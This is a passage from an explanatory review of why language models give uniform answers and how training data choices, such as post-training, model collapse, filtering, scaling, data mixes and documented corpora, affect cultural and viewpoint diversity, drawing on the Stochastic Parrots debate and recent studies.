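The web's word frequencies can't be the direct cause. Parikh calculated that if models drew from the same set of answers in proportion to how common the words are, they would give the top answer 12% of the time on average, but the real figure was 63%. Models asked for a vegetable said "carrot" 92% of the time and almost never "potato", even though "potato" is the more common word. Still, models can also learn from the web how often people give a word as an example of a vegetable, which differs from how often the word occurs.

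Preference training can turn a mild favourite into a near-certainty. Raters tend to prefer the more familiar of two equally correct answers, according to research that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites. Developers usually raise a model's expected reward $r$ while penalising it for moving away from its starting probabilities $P_0$. The best solution to that problem is

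$$P(y)\propto P_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If all answers are equally good but raters add a bonus of $\alpha\ln P_0(y)$ for familiarity, this becomes

$$P(y)\propto P_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Three equally good metaphors might start with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%. If training raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to total 100%, the probabilities become about 87, 11 and 2%. The third metaphor almost disappears even if no rater dislikes it.

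In practice, much of the loss can happen before raters are involved. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several versions of Olmo 3, all from the same pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the change in variety at each stage, in percentage points of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Rewards for checked answers | Variety left |
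|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | the only stage | 93% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, and it lost the most variety at that stage. The Instruct version, which started from the Think version after its first stage, used examples from more sources and regained part of the lost variety. This suggests that the loss came from training on model-written examples and from the lack of variety among the models that wrote them, although the two versions also differed in other ways. RL-Zero, which learned only from rewards, kept almost all of its variety.

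Some of the lost variety was worthless. A pretrained model can get a sum wrong in many ways, so its answers become less varied as it learns to get the sum right. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, the final models' stories beat the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons, though they had less than half the variety.

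Other evidence suggests that the favourites are present before post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked pretrained models to complete "time is" and got varied metaphors, including a rubber band and a worm. When they made the text look like an assistant's by putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the request, 87% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river. The model had received no post-training, but its pretraining data may have contained some chatbot conversations, so this doesn't prove that the preference comes from people's writing.

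Fortier and colleagues then post-trained the model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model kept writing about rivers and did not pick up the sandwich metaphor. Including an example with a river made rivers much more common. Five to seven copies of a strange metaphor were enough to teach it to the model, so their conclusion that post-training can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one is too strong. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a real case in which researchers traced one model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

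Parikh's results fit a combination of causes. When given a few leading candidate answers for each category, pretrained models already put the other models' most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Training them to imitate example answers then made them give that answer much more often. "Serendipity", however, appeared only with post-training. The largest Olmo model never picked it in 199 attempts before post-training, but picked it 14% of the time after the first stage.

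The choices developers make after pretraining can also undo the effect. Two DeepSeek models from the same original pretraining run, v3-0324 and v3.2, differed greatly in Parikh's test, and v3.2 was one of the three least conventional models tested. Pretraining gives models similar favourite answers, but post-training largely determines how often they give them, and a larger corpus doesn't address the effect of post-training.

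### When models learn from models

Bender and colleagues also warned in 2021 that generated text would enter the training sets of future models and pass its stereotypes on to them. The first part of this prediction has come true, because developers now train models on generated text deliberately and also collect it from the web by accident. Whether this makes models worse depends on what happens to the human-written text in the training sets.

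A simple calculation shows what could go wrong. Imagine a corpus of $n$ texts, and a model that writes the next corpus by drawing $n$ texts at random from the old one. A view that appears in $k$ texts disappears with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{n}\approx e^{-k}$$

and can never come back. A view with a single text has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, however large the corpus is. With 100 texts, the chance is practically zero, even if those 100 are a tiny share of the whole. Growth in a group's amount of text therefore protects it from bad luck. It gives much less protection from a model that prefers typical answers. In the example of the three metaphors, a second round of the same training on the first round's output would leave the favourite with more than 99.9%.

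In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on text written by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this degradation "model collapse". In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), Seddik, Chen and colleagues proved for a simplified language model that collapse is unavoidable if later generations learn only from generated text, but avoidable if the share of generated text in the training data stays below a certain limit.

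These experiments throw the human text away after the first round, or nearly all of it, which no developer has a reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept it and added each generation's output to the pile. In a simple statistical model where generated data replaces the old, the error after $n$ generations is $n$ times the original error. If the data accumulates instead, the error is at most

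$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

times the original. Each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, so its mistakes count for less and less. Experiments with language models agreed that accumulating the data prevented collapse.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on such a pile can avoid collapse and still do worse than one trained only on human data. Developers also filter the data they collect. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) added a filter that kept data close to a narrow reference sample. The smallest groups' share of the simulated data then fell, even when all the earlier data stayed in the pile. When new data replaced the old, the smallest group disappeared in two of the three settings. The simulation used artificial numbers rather than text, but its filter did the same kind of work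 as GPT-3's quality filter.

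## Can more or better-chosen data supply the missing diversity?

The diversity of a dataset depends on how developers choose text as well as how much they gather. Bender and her coauthors recommended choosing and documenting data instead of collecting ever more of it. Defenders of large models have answered that size isn't the problem, that larger datasets include writing by people whom smaller ones miss, and that developers can correct a model after training it on broad data.

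### Is size to blame?

Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher who also worked on the theorems about assertions, agreed with most of the Stochastic Parrots paper but thought it was wrong to focus on model size. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), he pointed out that small models can also waste energy, learn from bad text and repeat racist language. He worried that readers would conclude that small models are safe.

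Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the size of the training data. Goldberg then agreed that a large corpus isn't automatically diverse, but added that this only shows that "size is not enough". If someone managed to collect a large amount of high-quality text, he saw no reason to expect it to be worse than a small amount.

On diversity, the paper's argument mostly supports Goldberg, because the selection it describes works the same way whether a developer keeps a billion tokens or a trillion. A random hundredth of a lopsided corpus is just as lopsided and holds a hundredth as much text by each group. But Goldberg goes too far when he writes that none of the paper's concerns is about model size. Bender and colleagues warned that larger models leak more memorized personal details, and that a corpus can grow too large for anyone to document.

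Goldberg's other objection was political. In his reading, the paper assumed that a model should reflect the world as its authors would like it to be, when one might equally want a model of language as people use it. A model that had never seen a slur couldn't recognise one, so it would be useless for detecting abuse. Commenters answered that the paper lists risks and doesn't tell developers to remove all such language. They have a good case, since Bender and her coauthors criticised C4's list of banned words for deleting harmless pages. One commenter, crediting Bender, added that web text isn't a natural sample of language use. This is a problem for Goldberg's alternative regardless of one's politics, because a faithful model of the web reflects the language of people whose pages were crawled and kept after filtering.

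The philosopher of science Lissack was much harsher in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Working from a draft that circulated in December 2020, he called it advocacy presented as research, complained that it counted harms and ignored benefits, and listed twelve assumptions that he thought it should have stated. Some of these are caricatures. One is that nothing can ever offset an environmental cost, whereas the published paper recommends that developers weigh such costs before they build. The published version also briefly considers whether giving up ever-larger models would deprive marginalised people of benefits such as automatic captions. Lissack is right that it spends far more space on harms, which may be a fault in the paper but doesn't affect whether a given corpus is diverse.

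Lissack's question about who should choose the data is harder to answer. He had built a search tool on hand-picked sources, and he accepted that this works well when the developer knows in advance what people will use the tool for. But he argued that hand-picking loses rare signals and lets whoever chooses the sources censor them. C4's list of banned words supports his argument, because it removed text in African American English at the highest rate.

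But developers can't avoid the problem by declining to choose data. In slides for a talk to cognitive scientists, Bender (2022) argues that people treat datasets as representative because the datasets are large or seem uncurated, even though the people who built them made decisions at every point.

### What 100 billion images added

The best test of whether more data improves coverage comes from models trained on images and text. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models that match images with captions, as CLIP does. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web with almost no filtering, ten times as many as the largest dataset previously reported, and drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs.

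Every model saw 100 billion examples during training. A model with the smallest set saw each pair 100 times, and a model with the full set saw each pair once, so any difference comes from the variety of the data and not from longer training. These are the average error rates of the largest model, which has about 600 million parameters:

| Tasks | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
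| Standard benchmarks, mostly Western images | 27.3% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Culturally varied images | 46.7% | 41.8% | 39.5% |
| Captions in well-resourced languages | 53.4% | 43.1% | 41.8% |
| Captions in less-resourced languages | 86.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |

Scores on the standard benchmarks stopped improving at 10 billion pairs, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen no reason to collect more. Scores on the culturally varied tasks rose another 2.3 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.002$). Scores for less-resourced languages improved about twice as much as those for well-resourced ones.

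A group can benefit from more data even if its share stays the same. Telugu made up 0.036% of the data at every size, so the tenfold increase raised it from about 3.6 million pairs to 36 million. The error in finding the right picture for a Telugu caption fell from 84.4% to 79.6%. Coverage improved while representativeness stayed the same, much as in the imaginary corpus whose group kept a 1% share. For some languages, ten times as much data is still too little. Māori had a share of only 0.001%, or a million pairs in the full set, and its error stayed above 99%.

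The cultural gain is also narrower than it sounds, because about four fifths of it comes from three of the six tasks, in which the model has to guess where a photograph was taken. In the other three, the model has to recognise household objects and landmarks from around the world, and the error fell by less than one point on average. Guessing a family's country from a picture of their stove may matter less to a family in Burundi than recognising the stove.

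More data didn't reduce stereotyping. When asked to label a random picture "Male" or "Female", the largest model preferred "Male" about 85 to 87% of the time at every data size. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy gaps between groups narrowed overall, but the gap between the richest and poorest homes on household objects barely changed, from 32.2 points with 1 billion pairs to 32.1 with 100 billion.

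### Changing the mix

Wang and colleagues also retrained their middle-sized model after raising seven less-resourced languages to 1% of the training examples each. With the full dataset, the error in matching pictures to Filipino captions fell from 71.4% to 60.2%, while the error on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs, rose only from 28.5% to 28.8%.

For Filipino, changing the proportions helped far more than collecting extra data. With 10 billion pairs in the new proportions, the error was 62.7%, compared with 71.4% for ten times as many pairs in the old proportions. Hindi hardly benefited, so the result isn't a general rule. At the smaller size, the new proportions also raised the error in finding English captions for pictures by three to five points on two standard benchmarks. With the full dataset, that error barely changed.

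Changing the proportions doesn't create any text. Filipino made up 0.11% of the full dataset, so a model that gives it 1% of 100 billion examples sees each Filipino pair about nine times. To give Māori the same share, the model has to see each pair about a thousand times:

$$\frac{0.01\times100\text{ billion}}{1\text{ million}}=1{,}000$$

Repeating those million pairs a thousand times can't teach a model anything they don't contain, so someone has to find or write more text for languages in Māori's position.

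### What the filters cost

Developers usually go the other way and throw data out. To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues made three training sets of 5 billion pairs each. One was a random sample of English pairs. CLIP chose another by keeping pairs whose caption seemed to fit the picture, and a classifier trained on raw web data chose the last. The table gives the average error after 30 billion training examples:

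| How the pairs were chosen | Standard benchmarks | Culturally varied images |
|---|---|---|
| Random English sample | 23.2% | 49.5% |
| CLIP | 22.1% | 55.0% |
| Classifier | 23.4% | 61.8% |

CLIP's selection gained one point on the standard benchmarks and lost more than five on the cultural ones. The classifier's selection gained nothing on the standard benchmarks and lost twelve points on the cultural ones. The model trained on the classifier's selection recognised household objects slightly better than the model trained on the random sample, but it got 70% of the landmarks wrong, compared with 44% for the random-sample model.

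An earlier study by an overlapping team looked at a cruder filter, the habit of keeping only English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, compared a model trained on English pairs with one trained on pairs from the whole world, with the captions machine-translated into English. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower. These are the percentages of correct answers:

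| Task | English captions only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects around the world | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |

Filtering the data to English lowered accuracy most on pictures from poor households. The English-only model was right 29.9% of the time on pictures from homes living on less than \$200 a month, compared with 62.4% for the richest homes. Training on worldwide data reduced that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4.

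The order of training also mattered. A model that spent five sixths of its training on worldwide data and the last sixth on English pairs scored 70.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the English-only model, and still did better on landmarks, with 45.9%. Pouget and colleagues accurately present this as a way to improve cultural understanding without giving up standard performance, but the final English training erased more than half of the gain on landmarks.

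Larger datasets also help with rare languages and customs in text, because more examples make them easier to learn in any medium. The audits of C4 and GPT-3 show closely similar damage from filters. But political questions differ from landmark recognition because they have many defensible answers instead of one correct name. The image models also only choose among captions, so results from them can't show whether a larger corpus would make a chatbot's answers more varied. When Wang and colleagues built their image models into PaliGemma, a system that writes about pictures, more data brought no consistent gain.

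### Can developers correct a broad model afterwards?

A broad crawl that brings in text from unusual cultures also brings in abuse. The usual response is to remove the abuse before training, which risks also removing writing by the people it targets. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of including abuse instead. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the training text.

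Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts share directions in its activations. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

When a network's representation of toxicity is highly entangled with unrelated features, steering the network away from toxicity also disturbs those features. Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern in a toy network became less entangled as they added examples of it. A model trained on more toxic text might therefore represent toxicity more separately and be easier to steer away from it.

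To steer the model, they found the direction for toxicity with probes and shifted the activations away from it while the model was writing. This table gives the toxicity of the output on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts from a test called ToxiGen:

| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| C4 with 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

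Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more abusive than the clean model, but even weak steering made it less abusive than the strongly steered clean model. Strong steering is less useful than the score of 2.6 suggests, because it raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23. On a second set of prompts, the advantage nearly vanished at similar loss: the 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

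The benefit also depends on the training method and the amount of 4chan data. With one form of preference training, adding 10% from 4chan cut the toxicity score from 38.9 to 27.5, but when the models were trained to imitate example answers, it fell only from 39.3 to 37.6. Above 10%, steering became less effective again. Models trained on more abuse were also better at recognising it, as Goldberg had predicted.

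Removing unwanted text can sometimes make a model easier to control. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed knowledge of a subject such as medicine and then trained the model to refuse questions about it. The refusals worked better when the filter had deleted individual tokens, but not when it had deleted whole documents, possibly because the model only had to distinguish material it had been trained on from material it hadn't. Abusive text can also be rewritten before training. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces toxicity, but warns that strict settings can make the output more formulaic and weaken sarcasm and emotional force.

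None of these experiments tests diversity of viewpoint. Adding 4chan data may help a model recognize abuse, but it won't supply the missing blogs by older people. The experiments do weaken one reason for filtering a broad corpus heavily. Training on such data still carries a risk, because anyone who obtains the model without the steering gets the more abusive version.

### Training for several viewpoints

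Other researchers try to make models express a range of views directly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found that they pursue different aims under the same name. Suppose that 70% of a country's people support compulsory voting. A model could set out the main arguments on both sides ("Overton pluralism"), argue for whichever side the user chooses ("steerable pluralism"), or support compulsory voting in about 70% of its answers ("distributional pluralism"). A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a distributional model reproduces the country's opinions over thousands of conversations but still gives only one side to a person who asks once.

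Researchers have made some progress on each aim. In *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025) used only 50 annotated examples to steer models' answers closer to international survey results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses rewards to train a model to present several viewpoints, partly because of the concerns about biased data that Bender and her coauthors raised.

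Someone still has to decide whose views count. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) found that changing who rated a model's answers, or how their ratings were combined, changed how the model behaved. In another approach, developers build a separate model to stand in for each community and weight each model's answers by the community's size. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

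What a model learned in pretraining sets a further limit. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) cites research showing that models exaggerate the common perspectives in their data and either fail to learn the rarer ones or learn them without expressing them. Later training can bring out a view the model has learned but seldom expresses. If a view was never in the data, the model can at best guess at it from what others have written about the people who hold it. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), pretrained models partly match the opinions in their training text, which differ from those of the population.

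### Choosing and documenting

The paper's own remedy was to spend money on curating and documenting datasets, Bender and colleagues wrote, "rather than ingesting everything on the web". How much text this allows depends on what counts as documentation. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words. If 15 trillion tokens come to about 11 trillion words, reading them all would take

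$$\frac{11\times10^{12}}{30\times10^{6}}\approx370{,}000$$

working years. Nobody will ever document such a corpus by reading it. Developers can still record where the text came from, publish the filters and let others search the result, and several projects have done this on a scale that would have been hard to imagine in 2021.

FineWeb2, from the company Hugging Face, is an open collection of about 20 terabytes of web text in more than 1,000 languages. Its makers published their code and adjusted the filters to each language, instead of applying rules designed for English to all of them. In most of the languages they tested, models trained on it did better than those trained on earlier multilingual web collections. But the text comes from Common Crawl, so FineWeb2 has the same gaps. For many of the smallest languages, much of the text is Bible translations and Wikipedia.

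The Common Pile follows the 2021 advice more closely. It has 8 terabytes of text from 30 identified sources, all in the public domain or under an open licence. Two versions of Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, were trained on it and performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size. So careful selection can still produce a usable model, though those Llama models date from 2023 and had long been behind the best models when Comma appeared in 2025.

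The Common Pile is also mostly in English, and much of it is research papers, computer code and government documents. Few people put an open licence on a personal blog, so the older bloggers whom Bender and her coauthors wanted to include are probably harder to find in it than in a raw crawl. Comma did worse on some tests of everyday common sense, which its makers linked to a shortage of text about hobbies, sports and personal life. A well-documented corpus can still leave most people out. Documentation, like size, doesn't guarantee diversity, but it does let outsiders find out what is missing.

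Apertus is both open and large. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English. The developers published what others need to rebuild the corpus, and they excluded sites that had opted out of AI crawling.

On Romanou and colleagues' exam questions, the smaller Apertus had a much narrower gap between its scores in English and in the original languages than Llama 3.1 of the same size. Its broader training mix is one likely reason, although a model can also have a small gap because its English is weaker. The larger Apertus has more parameters, but its gap was no narrower.

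### Text that people write on purpose

For languages with almost no text on the web, the remaining option is to ask speakers to write or translate some. Masakhane, a network of African researchers and language speakers founded in 2019, has done this. By 2020 its members had produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, and some contributors had no formal training in the field.

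In *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), David Adelani and colleagues from this network collected translated news in 16 African languages and found that a few thousand good sentences per language improved translation substantially. This is strong evidence for choosing data carefully. It is also evidence for breadth, because the researchers used their sentences to fine-tune models already pretrained on huge multilingual collections. The small sets were so effective partly because those models had learned a good deal about language in general.

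This work takes people's time, and a translation can keep the outlook of the original. A Yorùbá version of an English news report adds Yorùbá sentences, but no Yorùbá reporter chose the story. Communities also have to trust whoever collects their words, and may want a say in how those words are used. Developers who crawl the web avoid these difficulties because they collect text without asking the people who wrote it.

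Collecting more data has different drawbacks. The first tenfold increase in Wang and colleagues' data cut the error in less-resourced languages by 13 points, but the next cut it by only three. Google's policy also kept the team from releasing the 100 billion pairs, so outsiders can't check whose pictures they contain. "Stochastic Parrots" raised the same documentation problem in 2021 about much smaller datasets.

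The two sides are closer on several points than their titles suggest. Goldberg accepts that size isn't enough. Pouget and colleagues call for an end to English-only pretraining, and Wang and colleagues conclude that common quality filters reduce cultural diversity, which is close to what Bender and her coauthors said about text filters. The Google researchers got their largest improvement for Filipino by changing the data mix, while Masakhane's translators got theirs by building on models with broad pretraining. The two sides still disagree about the rest of the web, the trillions of tokens that nobody has examined. Wang and colleagues would keep them for the rare material they contain, while Bender and her coauthors would leave out whatever developers can't afford to document.
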